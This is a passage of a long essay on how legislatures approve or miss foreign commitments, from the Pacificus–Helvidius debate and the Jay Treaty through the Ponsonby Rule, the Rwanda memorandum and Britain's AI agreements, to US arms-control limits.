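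Hamilton defended Washington under the pen name Pacificus. He opened *Pacificus No. 1* (1793) with the modest claim that somebody had to tell the warring powers where the country stood. The task fell to the president because Congress does not correspond with foreign governments and courts interpret treaties only when a case comes before them. Hamilton also argued that the president had a duty to preserve peace until Congress declared war, and that to do so he had to judge what the treaties required. He said the proclamation made no new law and only announced the nation's existing situation.

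He then made the much broader claim that the president holds all of the nation's executive power except where the Constitution says otherwise. He inferred this from a difference in wording. The Constitution gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted," but it says without any such limit that the executive power "shall be vested" in the president. Hamilton treated the Senate's share in treaties and Congress's power to declare war as exceptions to be interpreted strictly. On this theory, foreign-affairs powers that the Constitution does not mention go to the president. Since the Constitution does not mention binding agreements other than treaties, presidents would have a strong claim to make them alone.

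Hamilton also saw that a president can narrow Congress's choices without taking away its powers. A president who receives an ambassador from a revolutionary government recognizes that government, and so puts earlier treaties with the country back into operation. If the United States had had an offensive alliance with France, recognizing the new republic would have obliged Congress to go to war if France asked. Hamilton wrote that Congress could still follow its own judgment, but that the president might create "an antecedent state of things" that ought to influence it. He regarded this as a normal result of dividing power. It is also the main way an executive commitment can prevail even when the legislature has the formal right to refuse.

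### Madison's reply as Helvidius

Madison answered that August in *"Helvidius" No. I* (1793). He argued that a law must exist before it can be executed, whereas a treaty creates a new law for the courts to apply and the executive to enforce. A declaration of war likewise replaces the laws of peacetime with new ones. If making treaties and declaring war were executive powers, the power to execute laws would include a power to make them, which Madison called an absurdity in theory and "in practice a tyranny." He also distrusted the executive's motives, arguing that the people who will conduct a war are poor judges of whether to start one.

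Madison still let the executive serve as "a convenient organ of preliminary communications" with foreign governments and carry out the final decision. But in his view it had no claim to the "essential agency" that makes a treaty or a declaration of war valid.

Madison thought that Hamilton, writing as Pacificus, had borrowed from Britain the doctrine that treaty and war powers are executive, since both were royal prerogatives there. He also dismissed Locke, writing that the chapter on prerogative showed the philosopher's reason "clouded by the royalism of the Englishman." That criticism is only partly fair, because Locke held that the legislature was supreme.

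Madison ended with his most damaging evidence. Without naming Hamilton, he quoted the passage from *Federalist* 75 that calls it "arbitrary" to class treaty-making as executive, and remarked that its author had written it before any person or measure could bias him. In 1788 Hamilton had written that treaty-making belonged to neither branch but leaned toward the legislative, and by 1793 he was calling it an executive power that the Senate's consent merely qualified. He had also changed his mind about receiving ambassadors. The Supreme Court (2015) noted in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* that he had called it "more a matter of dignity than of authority" during the ratification debates. His earlier account deserves more weight as evidence of what people consented to, because it was the one they had when deciding whether to ratify.

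Despite the inconsistency, Hamilton's modest argument was enough to defend the proclamation, since Washington had interpreted a treaty rather than made one. Madison's theory also has gaps, because a statement that a country will stay out of a war, or a promise to hold talks, changes no law and so is hard to describe as legislation.

The broad claim has lasted longer, but its historical basis looks weak. In *The Executive Power Clause* (2020), the legal scholar Julian Mortenson reviewed founding-era debates, committee files, letters and diaries to see whether people then understood "the executive power" to mean all the powers of an eighteenth-century monarch. He concluded that this reading is "demonstrably wrong."

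### A treaty approved in secret

The proclamation kept the country out of the war, but British warships went on seizing American merchant ships and forcing sailors into the Royal Navy. In 1794 Washington sent Jay, by then chief justice, to negotiate in London. Senators from the emerging Republican party of Jefferson and Madison asked what Jay's instructions would be, but the Federalist majority voted down the request. The framers had expected the Senate to advise before talks as well as consent afterwards, and Washington had earlier asked it to approve negotiating instructions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Senate never recovered this power to advise beforehand.

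The treaty reached Philadelphia in March 1795, just after Congress had adjourned. Britain promised to give up its forts in the Northwest and to arbitrate old claims, but it did not agree to respect neutral trading rights or to stop taking sailors from American ships. Washington kept the text secret until the Senate met in June. Senators defeated a motion to publish it and then approved the treaty by 20 votes to 10, exactly the two thirds required, on condition that Britain revise an article restricting American trade with the West Indies.

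The public saw the treaty's terms only because Senator Stevens Thomson Mason of Virginia leaked them to a newspaper, saying the government had "improperly withheld" them from the people. Crowds burned Jay in effigy, and someone hit Hamilton on the head with a rock when he defended the treaty in New York. Washington ratified it anyway, Britain accepted the change, and the treaty took effect in February 1796.

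This secrecy differed from the kind Jay had defended in 1788. The negotiators had already signed, so publishing the text would have exposed no informants and few bargaining positions. Washington feared the public reaction that his opponents hoped publication would provoke. He may have been right that an early uproar would deprive the country of a peace it badly needed. But a government can't claim that citizens consented to a treaty if it hid the finished text because they might reject it.

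### The House and the money

The House had to approve the money needed to carry out the Jay Treaty. In March 1796 it asked Washington for Jay's instructions and correspondence, except any papers that an ongoing negotiation made it improper to disclose. Washington refused, arguing in his *Message to the House of Representatives Regarding Documents Relative to the Jay Treaty* (1796) that full disclosure, even after a treaty was concluded, could damage future negotiations. He said that the Senate had seen all the papers and that the House could need them only for an impeachment, which it had not mentioned. He added that the Constitutional Convention had explicitly rejected a proposal that no treaty should bind the country unless a law ratified it.

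Madison had already set out the other side in a *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty* on 10 March. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade, war, armies and money, and a treaty may deal with any of them. If a treaty could do one thing for which the Constitution requires an act of Congress, he argued, it could do them all. The president and Senate could ally with a country at war and promise it troops and subsidies, and if Congress had to obey, its members would be "mere heralds" of the war. Congress also may not fund an army for more than two years at a time, so that a newly elected House can refuse to continue it. A treaty that obliged the House to pay for four years would take away that power to refuse.

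In a second *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty*, on 6 April, Madison said the House wanted a say only where a treaty touched subjects that the Constitution had given to Congress. He conceded that the president could withhold papers that were unsafe to release, but not that the president could decide what the House needed for its own work. He also argued that the framers' private votes could not settle the Constitution's meaning, because the Convention's draft had been "a dead letter" until the people ratified it through their state conventions. The House agreed with him about its role in treaties. Its resolution, quoted in *Tucker's Blackstone*, asserted a "constitutional right and duty" to deliberate on whether to carry out a treaty that touched Congress's subjects.

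Madison's earlier arguments were awkward for the position he took in 1796. As Helvidius, he had described the Senate's two-thirds rule as a substitute for the consent of the House, and the Council on Foreign Relations says he had argued against his later position at the Convention. He could reply that the Senate's larger majority replaces the House in making a treaty but not in passing the laws to carry it out. That reply is coherent, but it means a foreign government can have a valid treaty that the House declines to carry out.

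On 29 April the vote on funding the treaty tied. Frederick Muhlenberg, who had the deciding vote, was expected to side with Madison but voted for the money. The House approved it the next day by 51 votes to 48. Muhlenberg's brother-in-law stabbed him, and he lost his seat at the next election.

### Whether one chamber's consent is enough

Supporters of the treaty argued that it was already law, so a House that refused to carry it out would be repealing a law without the Senate. They also worried that no foreign government could rely on a treaty if the House might still block it. Madison replied that Congress acts for the people in making laws just as much as the president and Senate do in making treaties. He added that Britain could not complain, since its own government had asked Parliament for the legislation the treaty needed.

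Agreements can survive such a refusal. Jefferson's manual mentions that Parliament rejected the commercial articles of the Treaty of Utrecht, which helped end the War of the Spanish Succession, and that France kept to the rest of the treaty. A government that knows a legislature must approve the money can also allow for a possible refusal when it negotiates.

The bigger problem is that members voting on a promise already made may feel obliged to keep it. Madison suspected that each body to consider a treaty might approve it mostly because earlier ones had, and he expected Congress to be very reluctant to reject one that had come so far. When the House considered the Jay Treaty in April 1796, the president had already ratified and proclaimed it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many western members who had strongly opposed the treaty voted for the money because the same bill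 paid for frontier forts. The 51 votes for the appropriation are therefore poor evidence that a majority of the House accepted the treaty.

The Senate's consent seems enough for promises that the president and Senate can keep by themselves, but not for those that depend on the House. If the House has to provide the money, it should vote before ratification. John Adams, in *Adams Family Correspondence, volume 11*, told his wife that the trouble would last as long as the people chose one house and state legislatures the other. Voters have elected senators directly since 1913, so the difference Adams blamed is gone, but the House still has to approve the spending.

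Historians have mostly judged the treaty favorably. Joseph Ellis, whom the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, credits it with postponing a war with Britain until the United States was better able to fight one. That outcome is a strong example of legitimacy from results, though nobody in the House could have known of it in 1796. It does little to justify the secrecy, because the treaty survived publication, an amendment by the Senate and a fight in the House.

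### The "sole organ" and the courts

The best-known judicial support for executive power over foreign affairs comes from the Curtiss-Wright case. In 1934 Congress authorized Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to the countries fighting over the Chaco region of South America, and he did so the same day. Prosecutors then charged the Curtiss-Wright company and others with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia. The defendants argued that Congress had unlawfully given its lawmaking power to the president.

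The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Justice George Sutherland argued that power over foreign affairs had passed directly from the British Crown to the American union, and that the federal government would have it even if the Constitution had never mentioned it. He could have ruled on the narrower ground that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs. He also quoted John Marshall, who had told the House in 1800 that the president is "the sole organ of the nation in its external relations."

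Even if Sutherland's history is right, it shows only that the federal government as a whole has these powers, not that the president does, and by Sutherland's own account the Continental Congress used them first. The quotation from Marshall is also weak evidence that the president has them. In *The "Sole Organ" Doctrine* (2006), Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress explains that Marshall was defending President Adams for handing a sailor over to Britain under the extradition article of the Jay Treaty. Marshall was therefore talking about a president carrying out a treaty that the Senate had approved.

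The Supreme Court soon applied the phrase to commitments, using it in 1937 when it upheld Roosevelt's claims agreement with the Soviet Union. But that agreement did not contradict any act of Congress, and the main question was whether it could override state law.

In *Zivotofsky*, the secretary of state relied on *Curtiss-Wright* (1936) to claim "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers" for the president. The Supreme Court held that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognize, but it refused to accept the broader claim. It said that Sutherland's description of presidential power in *Curtiss-Wright* was unnecessary to the decision in that case, and that Congress makes the law in foreign affairs as it does at home. The Court declined to decide whether Hamilton's reading of "the executive power" was correct.

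Even so, the legal scholar Jean Galbraith, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power* (2015), thinks the opinion as a whole suggests that Sutherland's language still has influence. The Court repeated, for instance, that only the president can negotiate treaties. Marty Lederman pointed out in *Just Security* that even the executive branch distinguishes negotiating from committing. In its view, a president could negotiate terms that a statute forbids, but would then have to persuade Congress or the Senate to accept them.

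### Which arguments reach the commitment itself

The arguments for executive control support letting the president negotiate a treaty, but they give no reason to deny the legislature a vote on the finished text. Legislators can judge a treaty without knowing who supplied the intelligence behind it, so a vote would not endanger informants. The president would still speak for the country and bring the experience and continuity that Jay and Hamilton wanted in a negotiator.

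Speed is the exception, as it was with Locke's argument. A ceasefire might not survive a long wait for a vote, though the legislature could still vote on it after convening. The Jay Treaty took about fifteen months from signature to proclamation, and Britain accepted a change to it during that time.

Hamilton's broad reading of "the executive power" would allow presidents to make commitments as well as negotiate, but it depends on disputed history and is inconsistent with what he told the public in 1788. The recognition power also supports some commitments, such as the Soviet claims settlement, but it is narrow. Hamilton's more modest argument for the proclamation is stronger. Washington announced how he understood an existing treaty, and Congress could have overruled him by declaring war. Congress later ended the French alliance by statute, in 1798.

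## The British Parliament and treaties, from the secret pacts of 1914–18 to memoranda on AI

Britain left the treaty power with the Crown, whereas the US Constitution gave the Senate a vote on treaties. By 1914 ministers who depended on the House of Commons used this power in the king's name, and they could still ratify most treaties without asking Parliament. During the First World War, a group of politicians and writers came to believe that ministers had committed the country to fight without telling the public. Their campaign for democratic control of foreign policy produced the rules that Britain still applies to treaties. Those rules do not cover memoranda and declarations, which Britain has used for some of its main promises on artificial intelligence.

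### Staff talks and secret treaties

From 1906, British and French officers planned how a British army would fight beside the French if Germany attacked. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, allowed the talks, but most of the Cabinet did not learn of them until 1911. In November 1912 Grey and the French ambassador exchanged letters stating that the plans committed neither government to fight, but that the two governments would consult if either expected an attack. Meanwhile, the French navy was concentrating in the Mediterranean. In March 1913 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, assured the Commons that Britain was under no obligation "not public and known to Parliament" that would compel it to go to war.

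Asquith's answer was legally correct. But on 3 August 1914 Grey told the Commons that France's northern coast was undefended because the French had trusted in British friendship, and he asked members to consider what that friendship required. He read them his letter of 1912 but left out the last sentence, which mentioned the plans of the two general staffs. Hamilton had expected presidents to create circumstances that would influence Congress's decisions, and Grey did much the same to the Commons through plans its members had never seen.

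It is less clear that the talks brought Britain into the war. Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in a public treaty of 1839, and the invasion won over many Liberals who would have opposed fighting for France alone. The Commons also heard Grey before Britain declared war, and most members supported him, though they had had no chance to question the plans during the previous eight years.

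Once at war, the government made secret promises in writing. In 1915 it agreed that Russia should have Constantinople after an Allied victory, and in the Treaty of London it promised Italy a large part of Austria's Alpine and Adriatic territory for joining the Allies. In 1916 Mark Sykes and François Georges-Picot divided much of the Ottoman Middle East between Britain and France. The Bolsheviks found these agreements in the Russian archives when they took power in November 1917. Leon Trotsky, their commissar for foreign affairs, began publishing them within weeks, and British voters learned what their government had promised when the *Manchester Guardian* printed them in English.

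### The demand for democratic control

The Union of Democratic Control formed in the first weeks of the war. Its early leaders included the future prime minister Ramsay MacDonald, the Liberal MP Arthur Ponsonby and the journalist E. D. Morel. According to the Hull History Centre's *Union of Democratic Control*, they believed that secret military agreements with France and Russia had dragged Britain into the fighting. In September 1914 they issued four "Cardinal Points." The first, as 1914-1918-online summarizes it, was that no territory should change hands until its population had voted. Another was that no "Treaty, Arrangement, or Undertaking" should be made in Britain's name without Parliament's sanction. Including "Arrangement" and "Undertaking" was important because a rule about treaties alone would not have covered the letters of 1912.

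In October 1918, Ponsonby asked in the Commons whether the government would change the constitution so that Parliament had to approve all treaties and declarations of war (Hansard, 1918). Andrew Bonar Law replied for the government that this was impossible to deal with by question and answer. When Ponsonby warned that Britain was lagging behind more democratic countries, Bonar Law answered that other nations were "falling into line with us." He evidently thought that having ministers who answered to Parliament provided enough democratic control.

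By then Woodrow Wilson had taken up the cause. The first of his Fourteen Points, in January 1918, called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at." Two months later he explained that this ruled out secret agreements but not private discussion of delicate matters. At the Paris peace conference he bargained in private with the British and French leaders, who still felt obliged to honor the Treaty of London. Wilson, whose country had never signed it, refused to treat it as binding on him. The Covenant of the League of Nations then required members to register every new treaty for publication, and no treaty was to be binding until it was registered.

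### Whether the public can judge foreign policy

Many people doubted that more public involvement would improve foreign policy. Alexis de Tocqueville had argued in *Democracy in America* (1835) that foreign policy needs almost none of the qualities peculiar to democracy and nearly all of those that democracy lacks. He thought democracies were bad at keeping secrets, waiting patiently and sticking to a plan when it runs into trouble. His main example was the crisis of 1793, when Americans sympathized so strongly with France that, in his view, only Washington's character and popularity kept the country out of a war with Britain.

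The American journalist Walter Lippmann reached a similar conclusion by studying how people form opinions. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that citizens cannot see most of the world and respond instead to pictures of it in their heads, which they take from newspapers and stereotypes. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he concluded that ordinary people cannot direct policy and can only support or oppose those who do. In *Essays in the Public Philosophy* (1955) he blamed mass opinion for vetoing the judgment of better-informed officials, with disastrous results in both world wars.

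These are serious objections to letting the public run foreign policy, but the Union wanted members of Parliament to approve commitments, and members have time to study a text and colleagues who know the subject. Tocqueville's example is also less one-sided than he suggested, since the House of Representatives funded the Jay Treaty three years later even though crowds had burned Jay in effigy. Officials working in secret had not obviously done better. In the Middle East, British officials made promises to the French, the Arabs and the Zionists that they then struggled to reconcile.

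Lippmann's theory gives a reason for publishing treaties. He believed that outsiders who can't judge the merits of a decision can often tell whether the people making it followed an agreed procedure. They can't do that if they don't know the decision exists. Lippmann had also helped write an official commentary on the Fourteen Points, which explained that Wilson's first point banned secret agreements but allowed confidential talks.

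The Treaty of London shows where the line between the two falls and why governments are reluctant to draw it there. Italy was bargaining with both sides in early 1915, and publicity would have ended the talks. After signing, Italy still needed a few weeks to prepare for war. Once it had entered the war in May, the main reasons for secrecy were that the terms would embarrass the Allies and encourage the Slavs of the Adriatic, whose homes Britain had promised to Italy, to fight harder for Austria. Those reasons had some military force, but they amounted to hiding the treaty because of how people would react to it, including those with the most cause to react.

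### Ponsonby's two pledges

Labour formed its first government in January 1924, with MacDonald as prime minister and foreign secretary and Ponsonby as his deputy at the Foreign Office. In February Morel asked MacDonald for a rule covering verbal understandings and joint planning by military staffs as well as treaties, as Hansard (1924) records. Ponsonby announced the government's policy on 1 April, during a debate on peace with Turkey.

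The policy became known as the Ponsonby Rule. According to Hansard (1924), Ponsonby said the government would lay every treaty before both Houses for 21 days between signing and ratifying it. The government would find time to debate important treaties and, since it could not decide for itself which ones were important, any others that the opposition or another party formally asked to debate.

Ponsonby did not offer a vote on every treaty, because he thought that would burden the House with unnecessary business. "The absence of disapproval may be accepted as sanction," he said. This fell far short of what the Union had demanded in 1914. Silence is decent evidence of consent only if members can easily object, so the rule relied heavily on the promise of a debate.

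Ponsonby then made a second pledge, which later governments have been much less willing to recall than the first. Some commitments might involve serious obligations, he said, "although no signed and sealed document may exist." While Labour was in office, it would tell the House about all agreements, commitments and understandings that might bind the nation to specific action. He did not want the country to discover an "obligation of honour" only when it had to act on one. He avoided giving examples, but he was plainly describing Grey's position in August 1914. For these commitments, he promised only to inform the House and did not guarantee a debate.

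Ponsonby chose not to legislate because a later Parliament could repeal any act, and he thought British rules lasted longest when they rested on custom. He admitted that he could not bind future governments. A later speaker called the plan an "Americanisation of the British Constitution."

The Conservatives returned to power that autumn and dropped the custom. In a debate the following March, a supporter of the rule argued that a House which had long refused to tolerate secret commitments of money should not tolerate secret commitments of "the blood of the nation" (Hansard, 1925). Labour restored the 21-day period in 1929, and later governments kept it. The Hansard Society's *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* concludes that Ponsonby "succeeded too well." Governments now routinely publish treaties before ratifying them, so Parliament gains little from a procedure designed mainly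 to bring them into the open.

### What the 2010 Act lets the Commons stop

Parliament put the 21-day wait before ratification into law in the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. Ministers must lay each treaty before Parliament and explain its provisions and why they want to ratify it. Each Commons vote against ratification starts another 21-day wait, and this can repeat without limit, so a majority could in theory block a treaty forever. A minister can extend the first period, or skip the procedure in exceptional cases, but cannot skip it after either House has voted against ratification.

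The Act does not include Ponsonby's promise to find time for a debate, and without a debate there can be no vote. When the bill was before Parliament, the minister Chris Bryant assured members that the government would provide time and that the Commons "would always have the right of veto." But governments control most of the Commons timetable. PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, by the then chairs of the committees most concerned with treaties, lists trade agreements with Australia and New Zealand among those for which ministers refused a debate. Ministers refused again in 2025 over the agreement to give Mauritius sovereignty over the Chagos Islands, where Britain and the United States have a military base. Goldsmith's *Treaty scrutiny* (2025) notes that the Commons has never used its power to delay.

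In a Lords debate in March 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Callanan argued that the Chagos refusal broke Ponsonby's pledge and made the Commons' veto "in essence, worthless" (Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026). He asked whether the government still considered itself bound by the rule. The Foreign Office minister, Baroness Chapman, replied that she did not know why the Commons had not had its debate.

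The Act does not cover memoranda, because it defines a treaty as a written agreement that is binding under international law. Jill Barrett, a former Foreign Office lawyer, told a Commons committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that a document is a treaty if the parties intend it to be binding, and that a nonbinding text can look quite similar. Ministers and their foreign counterparts can therefore determine whether Parliament has any formal role by choosing which kind of document to write. The Act also does not cover some binding treaties, because they take effect on signature and need no ratification.

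Peers have argued that Ponsonby's second pledge should fill this gap. In May 2022 one of them pointed out that the Act covers only treaties, so it could hardly have replaced his statement about other commitments (Hansard, 2022). The Foreign Office denied that there had ever been a convention of routinely publishing nonbinding arrangements or submitting them for scrutiny. In an answer in April 2026, it repeated that the Ponsonby Rule "did not apply to Memoranda of Understanding" and added that some memoranda, such as those on defense, have to stay confidential (UK Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026).

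The government is right that the 21-day rule only ever covered treaties, and that Ponsonby spoke only for the government of the day. But its answer does not address the other half of his statement. A memorandum that commits Britain to act in certain circumstances, and that ministers would feel dishonorable breaking, is very close to what he promised to disclose.

### The Rwanda memorandum and the treaty that replaced it

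In April 2022 Boris Johnson's government agreed, in a memorandum of understanding with Rwanda, to send some asylum seekers there. Rwanda would decide their claims and settle those who succeeded. The text was publicly available on the government's website. When peers asked about scrutiny, the Home Office minister Baroness Williams said that the duty to lay agreements before Parliament "applies only to treaties," according to Hansard's *UK-Rwanda Asylum Partnership Arrangement Debate* (2022). Baroness Hayter, who had led the Lords committee that examines international agreements, complained in a debate recorded in Hansard (2023) that the memorandum had come into force on signature and bypassed Parliament, though it might affect thousands of lives.

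In Hansard's *Rwanda* (2023), the government argued that a memorandum lets the partners adjust technical details quickly. That is a reasonable argument for details such as flight schedules, but it does not explain why the main decision, to remove people to another country permanently, had to take the same form. A treaty could have settled that decision and left the details to a memorandum. UK Parliament's *Significant concerns about UK-Rwanda asylum arrangement expressed by Lords Committee* (2022) reports the committee's conclusion that the government should not have used "a mere political agreement," without scrutiny or enforceable safeguards. The Public Law Project's *Rwanda policy avoided parliamentary scrutiny* (2022) quotes the committee's objection to using prerogative powers this way where human rights are at stake.

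The memorandum also had effects that ending it could not reverse. The Home Office had paid Rwanda £240 million by the end of 2023. Parliament votes money to the Home Office every year, but in large blocks, and no member could vote on this payment by itself.

In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held the policy unlawful because Rwanda might send refugees back to countries where they would be in danger. Three weeks later the government signed a treaty with Rwanda, and in its explanatory memorandum (UK Government, 2023) it presented the safeguards as binding and specific obligations. Lord Goldsmith, who chaired the Lords committee until January 2026, has linked the change to his committee's criticism, but the timing suggests the court's ruling mattered more.

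The Rwanda treaty was a fair test of the 2010 Act because it had to go before Parliament. The Lords committee advised against ratifying it until the promised protections were in place, as PoliticsHome reported in *Lords Want Rwanda Safeguards In Place Before Treaty Can Be Ratified*. After the debate recorded in Hansard's *Asylum* (2024), the Lords backed the committee by 214 votes to 171, the first time either House had voted against a treaty under the Act. The Home Affairs Committee had recommended a Commons debate, but the government refused to allocate time for it, according to the briefing *International Agreements*.

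ConservativeHome's *Parliament should play a more active role* (2024) explains that ministers argued members had already debated the deal while considering a bill that declared Rwanda safe. The argument has some merit, since the Commons passed the bill, and a majority that voted to call Rwanda safe would surely have accepted the treaty. But the bill set out how courts and officials should treat Rwanda, and members had no opportunity to support the policy while asking for better safeguards in the treaty. The government ratified the treaty in April 2024, once the bill had become law. Labour won the election that July and abandoned the scheme, so voters did stop it, but only two years after ministers had agreed to it and after the government had spent a great deal of money.

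### A prime minister can lose the Commons

The best defense of the British system is that the Commons can remove the government at any time, so it does not need to vote on each treaty. In the 2026 debate, Baroness Lawlor, a Conservative member of the Lords committee, added that the main issue in the 2019 election had been who should settle the terms of leaving the European Union, and that giving parliaments more power over treaties could let them thwart what voters had decided.

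The Hoare–Laval plan of 1935 shows how this control can work. Sir Samuel Hoare, the foreign secretary, privately agreed with the French premier, Pierre Laval, to offer Mussolini a large part of Ethiopia, which Italy had invaded. French newspapers published the plan, which outraged British voters, who had just elected a government that promised to support the League of Nations against aggression. Conservative members turned on their own leaders, and within days, without a treaty vote, Hoare had resigned and the Cabinet had abandoned the plan. However, members rebelled only because someone had leaked the terms to the press.

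Party discipline makes such revolts rare. Members of the governing party who bring down a prime minister may lose their own seats, and few would risk that over one agreement. An act of 2018 required the Commons to approve Theresa May's agreement on leaving the European Union before she could ratify it. On 15 January 2019 members rejected it by 432 votes to 202, with more than a hundred Conservatives voting against it. The next day the House voted by 325 to 306 to keep her government in office, so her agreement would have survived if a confidence vote had been the only way to object.

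A confidence vote shows whether members prefer this government to the alternatives. Members can support a government while disliking a promise it has made, but May's critics could express both views only because a statute gave them a separate vote on her promise. A confidence vote is also no help with a text that Parliament never receives, such as a confidential defense memorandum, unless somebody leaks it.

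Ministers reply that a required vote would reduce their flexibility. Chapman said in 2026 that the present system lets Britain speak with "a single voice" and "act nimbly." Several peers who had been ministers or diplomats thought that a required vote would instead strengthen Britain's bargaining position. Lord Kerr, a former head of the Foreign Office, said that negotiators would be stronger if the other side did not know that ratification was "a foregone conclusion." American and European negotiators can refuse a demand by saying that their legislature would reject it, which British negotiators usually cannot do. Lord Lilley argued that members cannot amend a finished treaty and should therefore debate the government's aims before talks begin. This would give them influence over the content, but it would also show the other side what Britain wanted most.

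### Three promises about AI

Britain has joined two nonbinding commitments and one treaty that show how these rules work for artificial intelligence. The earliest is the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak's government held in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," and resolved to identify the risks together and keep meeting.

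The government published the declaration on the first day of the summit. Parliament was between sessions until the following week, so members could not question ministers about it beforehand or at the time. This does not seem a serious loss, because the declaration coerces nobody and does not require Britain to pass a law or spend money, and no later government would need to withdraw from it. At the end of 2026 it is still a political statement whose influence depends on whether governments act on it. Keir Starmer's government declined to sign the statement from a later summit, in Paris in February 2025, and did not need a vote to do so.

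The UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal, signed during Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025, is more specific. It covers nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the two governments' AI institutes would exchange staff, share methods for measuring AI models and setting standards for them, and work to understand the most advanced models. Because the deal is a memorandum of understanding, the government did not have to lay it before Parliament, and members could read it once it was published but could not block it.

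TechInformed reported that the memorandum creates no legal obligations, commits neither side to spend money, and allows either to leave by written notice. Those terms alone would not seem to justify a parliamentary vote, but the memorandum also lets the technology deal take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement between the two countries. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that the United States suspended the deal in December 2025 because its officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. The promise to cooperate on AI had become a means of pressing Britain to change its domestic law. Parliament would probably have to approve some of the changes the Americans wanted, but members would be voting with the technology deal already at stake.

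Parliament has also had trouble finding out what became of the deal. According to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), a minister was asked in January 2026 whether it was suspended. He did not use that word, but said Britain looked forward to "resuming work" as quickly as possible. In May a member was still asking about progress in setting up the ministerial working group that the memorandum provides for (UK Parliament, 2026). It is unclear how much of the planned work has since gone ahead.

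The third commitment is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Britain signed when it opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union. Its convention is a binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its reach is limited because states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and they have considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies, which develop the most capable models.

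Britain's signature did not make the convention binding on it, and ministers must take the text through the procedure in the 2010 Act before they can ratify. The European Parliament gave the consent required for the European Union in March 2026, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the vote as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Union ratified on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In the middle of the year, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories and only that one ratification, so Britain had not ratified by then. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe, which the European Union is not.

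The convention is the only one of the three that has to go before Parliament, and it was still not in force in the middle of 2026. Ministers could join the other two without waiting for a vote, a difference that a government in a hurry to respond to new AI systems will notice. But the British Parliament has not caused the delay, since 21 sitting days take a month or two and the government decides when they start.

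### What the Lords committee wants

The House of Lords set up its International Agreements Committee in 2020, as Britain was leaving the European Union. Kerr, who served on it, argued that leaving had made ministers less accountable for treaties than they were when Parliament passed the 2010 Act. Before Britain left, its members of the European Parliament could vote on the Union's trade agreements, and committees at Westminster could question ministers before they voted in Brussels.

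The committee reported in September 2025 that the Act was "a weak and insufficient mechanism" for holding ministers to account. It also complained that it had too little time. It had just over three weeks to report on the Chagos agreement, and Lord Hannay, another member, admitted that it once had to report on a treaty without taking any evidence. It asked ministers to grant one extension of up to 21 days on a reasoned request, unless they had compelling operational reasons to refuse. In the longer term, it wanted new legislation. Thornberry and Goldsmith, the two chairs who wrote for PoliticsHome, cite evidence that the constitutions of 148 countries require parliament to approve at least some treaties.

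Goldsmith's criticism in the 2026 debate applied directly to the technology deal. Since Britain left the European Union, governments have given Parliament three or four months to examine free trade agreements. He pointed out that smaller deals on technology or digital trade get no such treatment, and that memoranda get no scrutiny at all. WiredGov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025) reports that the committee recommended a registry of significant nonbinding instruments, and that a Commons committee had already asked for a public repository of all of them.

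The government replied in December 2025, according to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny*. It promised earlier notice of upcoming treaties and better explanations of them, but no change in the law. Chapman, who had been a Foreign Office minister for almost two years, told peers that most memoranda contain nothing contentious and concern things like shared values or protecting the rainforest. When a peer asked how many there were, she said, "I do not even know how many I have signed."

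Chapman is probably right that members would not want to vote on most of these documents. But she could not produce a list to support her claim that they are harmless, and the Rwanda memorandum was not. A registry would let members find the few that matter without delaying the rest, and it would not stop ministers from signing anything. The United States already has a reporting law that covers important nonbinding instruments. Governments already publish most AI memoranda, so a registry of them would add less than a right to a debate on the important ones.

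Neither would help with memoranda that have to remain secret. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee might, because its members already read classified material about the intelligence agencies. It, or a committee like it, could examine a confidential agreement on testing dangerous AI models without revealing the contents. That would come close to what Henry Neville proposed in the 1680s, but Parliament can appoint to the committee only people the prime minister has nominated, a weakness Neville would have recognized.

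## Arms limits with the Soviet Union, with and without a vote

In 1961 the US Congress adopted a rule much like the one the Union of Democratic Control had wanted for Britain, but only for arms limits. It barred presidents from committing the United States to limit its weapons unless the Senate approved a treaty or both houses passed a law. Over the next thirty years, the United States made four large arms commitments to the Soviet Union, and each was handled differently at home. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, and both houses approved the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons that Richard Nixon signed the same day. The Senate never voted on SALT II, the treaty of 1979, but the United States largely kept to it until 1986. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev went on television to announce deep cuts, with no treaty and no vote.

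### What the Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids

The rule is part of section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which set up an agency to prepare and negotiate arms agreements. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) quotes the original wording, which barred any action under any law that would "obligate the United States to disarm or to reduce or to limit" its forces or armaments, except through the treaty power or with further legislation. Congress later relaxed the rule slightly, and the version in the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* covers only "militarily significant" limits.

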